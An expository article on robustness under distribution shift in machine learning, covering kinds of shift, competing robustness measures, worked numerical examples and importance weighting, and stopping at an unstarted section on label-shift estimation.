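# Robustness under distribution shift, and generalising to an unknown test distribution

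## Training distributions, test distributions and kinds of shift

In machine learning, distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. A model here is a function, fitted to examples, that takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a prediction, such as a diagnosis. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution the training examples come from, and the *test distribution* is the one on which people use and judge the finished model. Many authors call them the source and the target. A mismatch between them can greatly reduce performance. *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by the vision researchers Torralba and Efros, in which a classifier that recognised people scored 99.6% on the image collection it was trained on and 11.8% on a different one.

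Robustness under distribution shift is how well a model performs when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. Researchers measure it in several competing ways. The robustness a developer can hope for depends heavily on how much they know about the test distribution in advance, which may be a great deal or nothing.

### Risk, and what the same-distribution assumption buys

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $P$ for the distribution that generates the pairs. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The *risk* of a model $f$ on $P$ is its expected loss:

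$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

With the 0–1 loss, risk is the error rate. Developers can't compute risk exactly because they have only a sample from $P$, so they choose the model with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$. This is empirical risk minimisation, called "ordinary training" here. If the examples come from several places, ordinary training pools them and ignores where each one came from.

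Low average loss on a sample is useful only if it implies low risk later on. The usual justification for that inference is the assumption that all examples, in training and in use, are drawn independently from the same distribution. This assumption also makes it easy to measure how well a finished model performs. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows that the standard deviation of a measured error rate is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, so 10,000 fresh test examples are enough to estimate the true error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A stricter calculation, valid for finite samples, gives about 15,000. Neither figure depends on the task or the size of the model.

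The assumption that the distribution stays the same also supports guarantees about training. Under it, learning theory bounds the gap between training error and risk for any distribution. For deep networks, those bounds require impractical amounts of data, perhaps trillions of examples, so practitioners mostly rely on a test set instead. Shift makes the test set unreliable too. Testing on ten thousand X-rays from one hospital gives the error rate there to within a percentage point, but it provides no information about the error rate at another hospital unless some further assumption connects the two.

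For someone deciding whether to trust a model, knowing which part of the distribution has changed is more useful than knowing that the training and test distributions differ. Strictly speaking, they surely always differ in the real world, as the teacher tells students in a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

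$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, while the probability of each label given an input, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not. A model that had learned $P(y\mid x)$ perfectly for every possible image would still predict as well as the inputs allow. Real models fit well where they had training data and extrapolate elsewhere, and this extrapolation causes the harm.

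*Label shift* means that the proportions of the labels, $P(y)$, change while the distribution of inputs for each label, $P(x\mid y)$, stays the same. The usual example is medical diagnosis, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses. Diseases cause symptoms, and the prevalence of a disease can change over time even when its symptoms do not. Suppose that 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a certain symptom. In a training set where half the people are ill, someone with the symptom has a 90% chance of being ill. In a population where 1% are ill, the chance is about 8%, so a model that learned the 90% figure will raise a lot of false alarms there.

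*Concept shift* is a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. In the textbook's example, the right name for the same soft drink depends on the region of the United States.

These definitions overlap. In the disease example, $P(y\mid x)$ fell from 90% to 8%, so read literally, the definitions make label shift a concept shift too. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) separate the kinds of shift by the direction of causation. They reserve covariate shift for problems in which the inputs cause the label, such as card fraud, where a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They reserve label shift, which they call prior probability shift, for problems in which the label causes the inputs. In their concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes and $P(x)$ stays fixed when inputs cause labels, while $P(x\mid y)$ changes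 and $P(y)$ stays fixed when labels cause inputs. If both distributions change at once, they consider the problem impossible to solve at present. Later usage is often looser. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, counts any change in $P(y\mid x)$ as concept shift, whether or not $P(x)$ also changes.

The distinction matters in practice because how much damage a shift does can be unrelated to how easy it is to detect. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, applied two artificial shifts to test batches and ran a detector that used only the inputs. Changing the proportions of the labels barely affected accuracy, yet the detector reacted wherever the inputs had moved substantially. Permuting the labels while leaving the inputs alone made accuracy collapse, but the detector stayed at its no-shift baseline. No detector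 limited to the inputs could have caught this second shift, because the inputs had not changed.

The definitions carry over to a *policy*, a learned rule that chooses an action from what an agent observes. Here the distribution is over environments (game levels, buildings, road junctions) and, within each environment, over the states the agent visits. Those states depend on the policy's own actions, so an early mistake can lead to situations absent from training even if the environment is unchanged. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) works this through for a policy that controls traffic signals from the number of vehicles in each lane. Heavier traffic than in training is a covariate shift. If the same vehicle counts now tend to develop quite differently over the next few minutes, that is a concept shift. (The paper's definition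 of label shift keeps $P(y\mid x)$ fixed, which is not the standard one; a change in label proportions with $P(y\mid x)$ fixed can only come from a change in the inputs, so it is a case of covariate shift.)

### How much the developer knows of the test distribution

A *domain* is one distribution in a family of related ones, such as the scans from one hospital. This term lets us grade problems by what the developer has before deploying the model.

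| What the developer has | Example | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| One training domain, nothing from the test distribution | Scans from one hospital, for use at any other | Single-source domain generalisation |
| Several training domains, nothing from the test distribution | Scans from five hospitals, for use at a sixth | Multi-source domain generalisation |
| Training data and unlabelled test inputs | The same, plus undiagnosed scans from the sixth hospital | Domain adaptation |
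| Training data and a few labelled test examples | The same, plus twenty diagnosed scans from the sixth | Few-shot fine-tuning |
| Training data and many labelled test examples | The same, plus thousands of diagnosed scans from the sixth | Transfer learning, or plain supervised learning |

Data from a single training domain do not show what might vary between domains. Data from several domains show which relationships held across them, but the developer can only assume that those relationships will hold in a new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) state in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that the developer must assume some statistical regularity which the unseen domain shares. Unlabelled test inputs reveal the new $P(x)$ but do not determine $P(y\mid x)$. They may also arrive only after deployment, one at a time or in small batches. Zhou and colleagues list that case separately,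 as test-time training. Labelled test examples are the only direct evidence about the new relationship between inputs and labels, and with enough of them the developer can train on the test distribution, which removes the problem of shift.

Papers use the names in the right-hand column differently. *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang) uses transfer learning as the umbrella term for any use of knowledge from one domain or task in another. Domain adaptation is close to one branch of it, in which the task stays the same and the test domain supplies no labels. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) puts the terms on a scale much like the one above, in which transfer learning has labelled test data, domain adaptation has unlabelled test data and domain generalisation has none. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) treats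 different labels in the test task as the distinguishing feature of transfer learning.

Even the meaning of "domain" varies between papers. Pan and Yang use it for the input space and $P(x)$ only, so they treat a change in $P(y\mid x)$ as a change of task, while Wang and colleagues use it for the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Terms for kinds of shift also vary. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one published definition of covariate shift in which $P(y\mid x)$ changes, although the term usually means that it stays fixed. Tamang and colleagues use "concept shift" for the appearance of classes that were absent from training, such as a fox shown to a model trained only on cats and dogs. Readers comparing papers have to check what data each method received, because they can't tell from the method's label.

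### A worked example: shape and background

Suppose a model must tell cows from camels, and half the animals are cows. From each photograph it extracts two clues. The animal's shape, seen rather poorly, points to the right answer 75% of the time, in training and everywhere else. The background, pasture or sand, points to the right answer 90% of the time in the training photographs and 10% of the time in the test photographs, which come from a country where farmers keep cows on dry land and camels on grass. Given the animal, the two clues are independent. Multiplying the probabilities gives every combination:

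| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Both clues right | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Only shape right | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| Only background right | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Both clues wrong | 2.5% | 22.5% |

When the background and the shape conflict in training, the background is right three times as often (22.5% against 7.5%). The best rule for the training distribution is therefore to follow the background and ignore the shape. This rule scores 90% in training and 10% at test. Ordinary training is working as intended when it learns this rule, and a million more training photographs would not change the rule. The background is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the label in training but not in every domain that matters.

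Now give the developer unlabelled test photographs. Without a single label, the developer can count how often shape and background agree. In training the figure was 70% (67.5% plus 2.5%), and at test it is 30%. If $b$ is the background's reliability, the clues agree with probability

$$0.75\,b + 0.25\,(1-b) = 0.25 + 0.5\,b$$

and setting this equal to 0.30 gives $b = 0.10$. The background has reversed. The developer can reverse the rule as well, answering "camel" on pasture and "cow" on sand, and score 90% at test.

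That calculation assumed that only the background's reliability had changed. But the background could still be 90% reliable and the shape's reliability could have dropped to 25%. The clues would then agree 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% of the time, as before, and the unlabelled photographs would look the same. Under this explanation the reversed rule scores 10%. Tasche (2023) makes the general point about estimating the mix of classes in a test set. Joint distributions that imply the same distribution of inputs can't be told apart from inputs alone, so the developer has to rule some of them out by assumption. Here, if the developer checks whether the background gives the right answer in three labelled test photographs and goes with the majority, they will pick the wrong explanation less than 3% of the time.

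*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) contains almost this experiment. A stable feature predicted the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain, while an unstable one was correct 95% and 70% of the time in two training domains and 10% at test. Ordinary training scored 9.9% at test, and a method that kept only the stable feature scored 74.9%. The paper's method scored 89.2%. It used predictions from the stable feature as provisional labels for the test inputs, corrected for their known error rate, and relearned how to use the unstable feature. The accompanying theorem requires that the two features be independent given the label and that the stable feature carry some information about the label. The stable feature can be barely better than chance, but the method then needs more unlabelled data. The method still reached 88.6% in a second experiment that broke the independence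 condition, so the condition may be stricter than necessary. Knowing which feature is stable is a harder requirement to meet. The two training domains gave evidence of this because the unstable feature's reliability differed between them, whereas the cows and camels example has only one training domain and so no such comparison.

Suppose the developer has no test data and knows only that the shape is 75% reliable and that the background's reliability $b$ is between 10% and 90%. The best accuracy anyone can guarantee is then 75%, which a rule that uses shape alone achieves at every value of $b$. No rule can guarantee more, because $b$ could be 50%, in which case the background gives no information and shape is the only evidence. The best guarantee would still be 75% if the developer learned that $b$ is either exactly 10% or exactly 90%. The accuracy of any fixed rule is linear in $b$, so its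 accuracies at 10% and 90% average to its accuracy at 50%, which is at most 75%, and at least one of the two must therefore be 75% or lower.

If the background turns out to be as reliable as it was in training, the developer has given up 15 points of accuracy for the guarantee. The guarantee also depends entirely on the assumed range of reliability. If the developer had known that the background would be between 80% and 90% reliable, following it would have guaranteed 80% accuracy, and discarding it as spurious would have been a mistake.

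## What it means to call a model robust

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare two imaginary classifiers. Model A's accuracy is 80% on an ordinary test set and 75% on a shifted one, while model B's is 90% and 76%. They want to call model A more robust because its accuracy falls by only 5 points, compared with 14 for model B. But model B is still the better choice for the shifted data, because it makes fewer mistakes there.

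### Five measures and two models

Papers use "robustness" for at least five quantities. In this section, $P$ is the distribution the ordinary test set is drawn from, usually the training distribution, $Q$ is the shifted distribution, and $\mathrm{acc}_P(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on $P$. With the 0–1 loss, accuracy is one minus risk.

| Measure | Formula | What a developer learns | Model A | Model B |
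|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted risk | $R_Q(f)$ | How often the model errs on the shifted data | 25% | 24% |
| Drop | $\mathrm{acc}_P(f)-\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)$ | What the shift costs this model | 5 points | 14 points |
| Worst risk over a robustness set $\mathcal{U}$ | $\sup_{D\in\mathcal{U}}R_D(f)$ | How badly the model can do on any distribution in the set | 25% | 24% |
| Effective robustness | $\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_P(f))$ | Whether the model does better under shift than its ordinary accuracy predicts | +8 points | −6 points |
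| Relative robustness | $\mathrm{acc}_Q(f')-\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)$ | Whether changing $f$ into $f'$ raised accuracy under shift | −1 point, if made from B | +1 point, if made from A |

Model B has the lower shifted risk, and model A has the smaller drop. Some authors express the drop as a ratio. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI agent's success rate under some disturbance by its ordinary success rate and caps the result at 1. On that scale model A scores 0.94 and model B scores 0.84. The ratio and the difference can rank models differently. A fall from 90% to 80% is larger in points than a fall from 40% to 32%, but it preserves more of the original accuracy (89% against 80%).

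The worst-risk row is calculated for a robustness set (the test distributions on which the model must do well) that contains only $P$ and $Q$. The two accuracies don't determine how the models would rank on a larger set. Adding a distribution on which model A erred 30% of the time and model B 40% would reverse the ranking.

Effective robustness needs more explanation because of the baseline $\beta$. Taori and colleagues treat ordinary accuracy as a confounder: better classifiers tend to do better on shifted data too, with or without any special protection against shift. They therefore fit a curve to many ordinary models and credit a model only with what it achieves above the curve. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the curve as

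$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

so the log-odds of a correct answer under shift are a linear function of the ordinary log-odds. The table uses an invented baseline in which the shift halves the odds ($w=1$, $b=-\ln 2$). A typical model with 80% ordinary accuracy, or odds of 4 to 1, then has odds of 2 to 1 under shift, which is 67%. A typical model with 90% falls to 82%. Model A beats its prediction by 8 points and model B misses its own by 6. The exact scores depend on the invented baseline, but model A comes out ahead under any baseline that rises by more than one point between 80% and 90%.

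Effective robustness and the drop in accuracy often rank models the same way, but not always. The halved-odds baseline predicts a loss of 13 points for a model at 80% and only 8 points for one at 90%. A model that falls from 80% to 70% therefore has positive effective robustness, while one that falls from 90% to 81% has negative effective robustness despite its smaller drop.

A score of zero means that a model loses about as much performance under shift as comparable models do, which may be a lot. The score also depends on which models are used for comparison. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, a 2022 paper that applies the measure to language models, fits the baseline to fully fine-tuned models, so those score about zero on average.

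The choice of ordinary test set can reverse which models appear more robust. Shi and colleagues compared classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with classifiers trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned ones. The YFCC models generally had higher effective robustness when the ordinary test set was ImageNet, while the ImageNet models had higher effective robustness when it was YFCC. Each group looked robust when the ordinary test set did not match its training data, because its low accuracy on that set led the baseline to predict low accuracy under shift. Shi and colleagues propose predicting accuracy under shift from accuracy on both ordinary test sets. In a similar comparison on a test set of small images, this cut the mean effective robustness of ImageNet-trained models from 3.9 points to 0.6.

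Relative robustness can only be measured by comparing a model before and after a change. If a developer used a new training method to turn model B into model A, effective robustness would rise by 14 points, but accuracy would fall on both test sets, so the method would not be useful. Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful method should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness.

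### Consistent but useless models

If half the animals in a set of photographs are cows, a model that answers "cow" to every photograph is right 50% of the time. Its accuracy stays at 50% at night, in snow or with a different camera, as long as half the animals are still cows. Its drop is zero, so by that measure it is more robust than model A. Under the halved-odds baseline, its effective robustness would be +17 points.

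Some authors accept this consequence. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines robustness as consistency between training and test error, and says that a model that does very poorly on both can still count as robust. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) postulates that a constant classifier is always maximally robust. Its definition measures whether predictions change, which is slightly different from measuring the drop in accuracy. If cows became a tenth of the animals, the constant classifier's accuracy would fall from 50% to 10% without a single prediction changing. By contrast, *Robust Processing and Learning*, a 2026 survey, calls a method robust only if its errors on the ordinary and the shifted distribution are both small.

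The problem also arises with real models. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested programs that predict where road users will go next, including a deliberately naive predictor with no map and no information about other traffic. In scenes with unusually many irrelevant road users, the naive predictor's error in the final position grew by 12%, from 11.4 to 12.8 metres. The error of Wayformer, a much stronger predictor, grew by 21%, from 2.4 to 2.9 metres. Ranking the two by degradation would therefore favour the naive predictor, despite its much larger error. Navarro and colleagues instead report two scores, one for quality relative to the naive predictor and one for stability relative to the same model without a controlled shift. Across five predictors, the two scores gave nearly opposite rankings.

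It seems best to report both a model's accuracy under shift and its stability, meaning how little its accuracy changes from the original distribution. A stable model can be inaccurate on both distributions, and readers can't tell from shifted accuracy alone whether the shift made the model worse.

### A definition with four parts

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a philosophical analysis that covers most of these uses. They argue that "robust" is incomplete until someone specifies four things: a *target* that should stay stable, a *modifier* that might disturb it, a *domain* of changes to the modifier, and a *tolerance* for how far the target may move. For target $T$, modifier $M$, domain $D_M$ and tolerance $\alpha$, the target is robust if

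$$d\big(T,\;T\mid do(M=m)\big)\le\alpha \quad\text{for all } m\in D_M$$

where $d$ is a distance between values of the target. The $do$ notation comes from the study of causation. It means setting the modifier to $m$, as an experimenter would, rather than observing cases in which it happens to have that value.

For robustness under distribution shift, the target is the model's performance in use and the modifier is the distribution it meets there. A hospital might choose scans from five makes of X-ray machine as the domain and 3 points of accuracy as the tolerance. The model is then robust if its accuracy on every machine stays within 3 points of its ordinary accuracy. If $Q$ is the only change in the domain, model A is robust at a tolerance of 10 points but model B is not. Both are robust at 15 points, and neither is at 4. Freiesleben and Grote let the application determine the tolerance,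 and would set it lower for a clinical tool than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

When the definition is applied to performance, a model is robust if its performance changes by no more than a set tolerance on every distribution in the robustness set. One failure is enough to break robustness, however improbable the distribution. A developer would want to count only losses, but the formula, read literally, also counts gains. A model whose accuracy rises from 80% to 95% therefore breaks a 10-point tolerance.

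The same scheme covers targets other than performance, such as a program's explanation for a refused loan. It also covers modifiers other than the deployment distribution, such as the choice of training algorithm.

### Robustness and generalisation

Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness is a separate concept from generalisation. Their argument is strongest for generalisation in the classical sense of low error on new data from the training distribution, because that sense assumes a fixed environment, while robustness concerns a changing one. The cows and camels example from the previous section supports this, since the rule that classifies by background generalises well in the classical sense but fails when the backgrounds are reversed.

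A theorem from Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, appears to contradict this. They call a learning algorithm robust if one can divide all possible examples into $K$ cells such that a new example has nearly the same loss, within $\epsilon$, as any training example in its cell. With $n$ independent training examples and losses of at most $M$, the gap between risk and training error is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

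$$\epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

For 100 cells, 10,000 examples, $M=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is 0.12. They also prove that a weaker form of this robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation. But in their setting the modifier is the individual example, which we replace with a similar one, and the distribution never changes. They use "generalisation" to mean a small gap between training and test error, which a constant classifier can also achieve. So classical generalisation is still distinct from robustness to shift, though the theorem does show that robustness to some other modifiers is closely related to generalisation.

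Freiesleben and Grote also call classical generalisation a necessary condition for robustness. Their formula doesn't include that condition, and a constant classifier can satisfy the formula with a tolerance of zero. The condition comes from their separate remark that analysing robustness is meaningful only once a model performs well enough in training conditions.

Their case for preferring "robustness" is weaker against "out-of-distribution generalisation", which means good performance on distributions other than the training one. They give three reasons. The first is that the rival term leaves open which distributions count and how large a loss is acceptable, but anyone can fix this by naming the distributions and the acceptable loss. The second is that robustness applies to explanations and predictions as well as performance. This is true, but it doesn't separate the concepts when performance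 is the target. The third is that robustness is causal and so can guide repairs. A developer does learn more about what to fix by changing only the X-ray machine than by testing at another hospital where everything differs. But this advantage comes from the design of the test, and researchers who study out-of-distribution generalisation can run the same experiment.

The two notions nearly coincide once the definition of robustness also requires low ordinary risk. Suppose ordinary risk is at most $r$ and the shift adds at most $\alpha$ anywhere in the domain. Then risk is at most $r+\alpha$ throughout the domain, which is out-of-distribution generalisation to a named set. Conversely, if risk is at most $c$ on every distribution in the set, including the ordinary one, no shift within the set can raise risk by more than $c$.

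### Posterior agreement

In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) argue against using accuracy to measure robustness. They want a measure that never rises as the shift grows and that distinguishes models only by their response to the shift. Accuracy usually meets the first condition but not the second, because it also depends on how well the model performed before the shift. For example, they argue that a perfect classifier and a constant one are equally unaffected by shift, but accuracy gives them different scores.

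Their alternative, *posterior agreement*, compares a model's output on $N$ inputs $x_i$ with its output on shifted versions $x_i'$ of the same inputs. It needs no labels. Let $F_j(x)$ be the model's score for class $j$ out of $K$, and convert the scores to probabilities with an adjustable sharpness $s$:

$$p_s(j\mid x)=\frac{e^{sF_j(x)}}{\sum_k e^{sF_k(x)}}$$

$$\mathrm{PA}=\max_{s\ge 0}\left[\log K+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\sum_{j=1}^K p_s(j\mid x_i)\,p_s(j\mid x_i')\right]$$

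The inner sum is the chance that two answers agree when one is drawn from each set of probabilities. High sharpness rewards pairs with the same prediction and heavily penalises pairs whose predictions differ, so the best $s$ balances these two effects. The result lies between 0 and $\log K$.

Suppose there are two classes, the model is equally confident in every prediction, and the shift flips a fraction $q$ of the predictions, with $q$ at most one half. The formula for posterior agreement then reduces to $\log 2-H(q)$, where $H(q)=-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)$. The score is 0.69 with no flips, 0.37 with 10% and 0 with 50%, and it depends only on the fraction of predictions flipped. If confidence varies between inputs, it also affects the score, since a flip lowers the score more when the model was sure of both answers.

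In tests with deliberately altered images, an undefended network scored well on an accuracy-based measure of robustness, especially when the attacks were weak, but consistently scored poorly on posterior agreement. Carvalho and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' confidence. The undefended network remained highly confident in its answers after an attack had fooled it, whereas the best-defended network became less confident.

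That information is useful, and a measure that works without labels is valuable where labels are expensive, but posterior agreement can't replace accuracy. In another experiment, on digit images altered in up to five respects such as colour and position, accuracy fell at the fifth alteration while posterior agreement held steady or improved slightly. Someone relying on the model to read digits would care about the fall. Carvalho and colleagues conclude from these experiments that the two kinds of measure complement each other. They also used posterior agreement to decide which stage of training to keep, and judged the results by accuracy on shifted images. Compared with choosing by validation accuracy, this method raised accuracy on those images in most settings, by up to 16.6 points, and lowered it in a few, by up to 2.8.

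The measure has two further limits. It requires pairs of inputs, which are easy to make by editing images but don't exist for two hospitals with different patients. It also assumes that the right answer is the same for both inputs. If a soft drink has different names in two regions, a model that uses the first region's name in both has perfect agreement but is wrong in the second region.

Stable predictions are useful when the model was accurate before the shift and the shift changes few true labels. Tibo and colleagues show that if a model has accuracy $a$, the shift changes the true label of at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, and the prediction changes for a fraction $\delta$, then accuracy under shift is at least $a-\epsilon-\delta$. For example, if a model has 90% accuracy and the shift changes 1% of labels and 4% of predictions, its accuracy under shift is at least 85%.

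### Naming the set of shifts

No classifier is robust to every distribution, because one can always construct a distribution in which the correct label always differs from the classifier's answer, making its risk 100%. The worst risk over all possible distributions is therefore the same for every classifier and can't be used to rank them. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, accordingly define robust risk relative to a set of feasible test distributions.

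Which model is more robust can depend on the chosen set of test distributions. In the cows and camels example, the shape rule had the lower worst risk over the wide range of background reliability, but the background rule did over the narrow range.

A developer who can't draw a boundary around the set of distributions can instead choose how to measure distance between them. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, a 2026 paper, discusses a method that lets expected loss exceed a chosen baseline by at most a constant times the distance from a reference distribution. The constant, called the fragility measure, describes how fast the excess loss can grow with distance. This avoids a sharp cut-off, but the developer still has to decide which distributions count as close.

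Adversarial robustness is the special case in which the set contains small changes that an opponent chooses. Take each example $(x,y)$ from $P$, let the opponent move the input by at most $\epsilon$, and keep the label. Since the opponent can choose the worst move for each example separately, the worst risk over the resulting distributions is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

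For images, a common limit is $\epsilon=8/255$, which allows each colour value to change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Random noise of the same size is a much milder test, because the change is picked at random from those permitted instead of by searching for the worst one.

The word "adversarial" is also used more broadly. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 compendium, applies it to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent to carry out an unauthorised task. It distinguishes this from faults in the agent's tools, changes in its environment and rewordings of its instructions. A planted paragraph is too large a change for the formula to cover, and a new camera or a change in the weather usually is too. A classifier that withstands every change of 8 steps may therefore still fail on images from another hospital's scanner. Taori and colleagues found that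 robustness to artificial changes was at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones.

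## Adapting when the test distribution is known

A developer who has a sample from the test distribution can use it to prepare for that distribution rather than for a whole set of possible ones. In domain adaptation the sample is usually unlabelled, and the methods differ mainly in what they assume about the missing labels. As before, $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ is the test distribution.

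### Importance weighting

Importance weighting makes a training example count for more if examples like it are more common at test than in training. It rests on an identity. If $p$ and $q$ are the densities of $P$ and $Q$, then

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

Weighting each example by $q/p$ replaces its training frequency with its test frequency. Under covariate shift the label probabilities cancel, which leaves the weight $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$. This weight doesn't involve labels, so unlabelled test inputs are enough to estimate it.

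Suppose a model reads scans of adults (region A) and children (region B).

| | Region A | Region B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training data | 90% | 10% | |
| Share of test data | 50% | 50% | |
| Model's error rate | 5% | 30% | 7.5% in training, 17.5% at test |
| Weight | 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | |

The model's error rises from 7.5% to 17.5% even though its error on each group stays the same. The weighted training error, 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 30%, is 17.5%, so the developer can predict the rise without any test labels.

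Weighting can also change which model the developer chooses. A second model that errs on 12% of adults and 15% of children has a training error of 12.3%, so the developer would reject it under ordinary training. Under weighted training the developer would choose it, because its weighted error is 13.5% and the first model's is 17.5%.

Weighting makes the average noisier, because a few heavily weighted examples now dominate it. A rule of thumb for the effective sample size is $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which here gives about 360 for 1,000 training examples. The rule assumes that losses are equally variable in both regions. But most of this model's errors fall in the small region, so for estimating its error rate the 1,000 examples are only as useful as about 200 labelled test examples. If children had made up 1% of the training data, their weight would have been 50 and the rule would have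 given about 40.

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed when the weights are worthwhile. With enough data, $q(x)/p(x)$ is the best weighting if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relationship. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. If the model can express the true relationship, equal weights are best, because the same parameters are right in every region. For samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between equal weights and $q(x)/p(x)$.

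In practice the developer has to estimate the weights. Estimating $p$ and $q$ separately and dividing tends to work poorly, according to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, because densities are hard to estimate. One alternative is to pool equal numbers of training and test inputs and train a classifier to tell them apart. If it assigns an input the probability $c$ of being a test input, the weight is $c/(1-c)$. In the example, five out of six children's scans in the pool come from the test sample, so $c = 5/6$, which gives the weight of 5. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) estimates the ratio from learned features, which have fewer dimensions than the raw inputs. On six datasets this had the highest mean test accuracy of four variants, but its guarantee weakens if the features lose information about the label.

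Weighting the training data can't correct for a group that is missing from them. Suppose the test data are 40% adults, 40% children and 20% newborns, and the training data contain no newborns. The first two groups contribute 14 percentage points of test error. Newborns could contribute anything from 0 to 20, so the total lies between 14% and 34%, and the training data can't narrow that range. With images, the whole test distribution may be missing from the training data. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, point out that synthetic and real images don't overlap at all.

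### Weighting in large neural networks

Shimodaira's result suggests that weights matter less for a model flexible enough to fit everything, and large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship between the weights and how often it did so. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a test photograph, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weights but different random starting points. However, the 82% figure compares majority votes of nine networks, which would raise agreement anyway.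 The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases.

This happens because training continues to change a network after it has classified every training example correctly, since the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network's outputs grow. A linear classifier's boundary then approaches the one with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training points. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that weights don't change this boundary because giving an example a weight of 5 is the same as including five copies of it, and copies of a point don't change its distance from the boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended this analysis to non-linear networks.

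Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that the same problem arises with squared loss, where weighted and ordinary training of very wide networks end at nearly the same model. This holds even if the weights change during training, as long as each settles at a positive value. A penalty on large parameters helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

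Byrd and Lipton did find that such a penalty restored some of the weights' influence, whereas dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. But the size of the correction then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to how far the distribution has shifted. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues instead changed the loss so that it falls more slowly for examples the model already gets right. In a theoretical label-shift problem, the largest-margin classifier has an error rate of at least one eighth however much data it has, while the error of their classifier approaches zero. Their proof sets the weights to roughly the cube of the standard ones. In experiments, the new loss raised test accuracy by up to 9 percentage points over weighted cross-entropy. Weighting can therefore work in large networks, although the standard method often doesn't.

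These results concern training. The identity still holds for any fixed model, so weights remain useful for estimating a network's test error from held-out examples.

### Estimating label shift from a classifier's outputs

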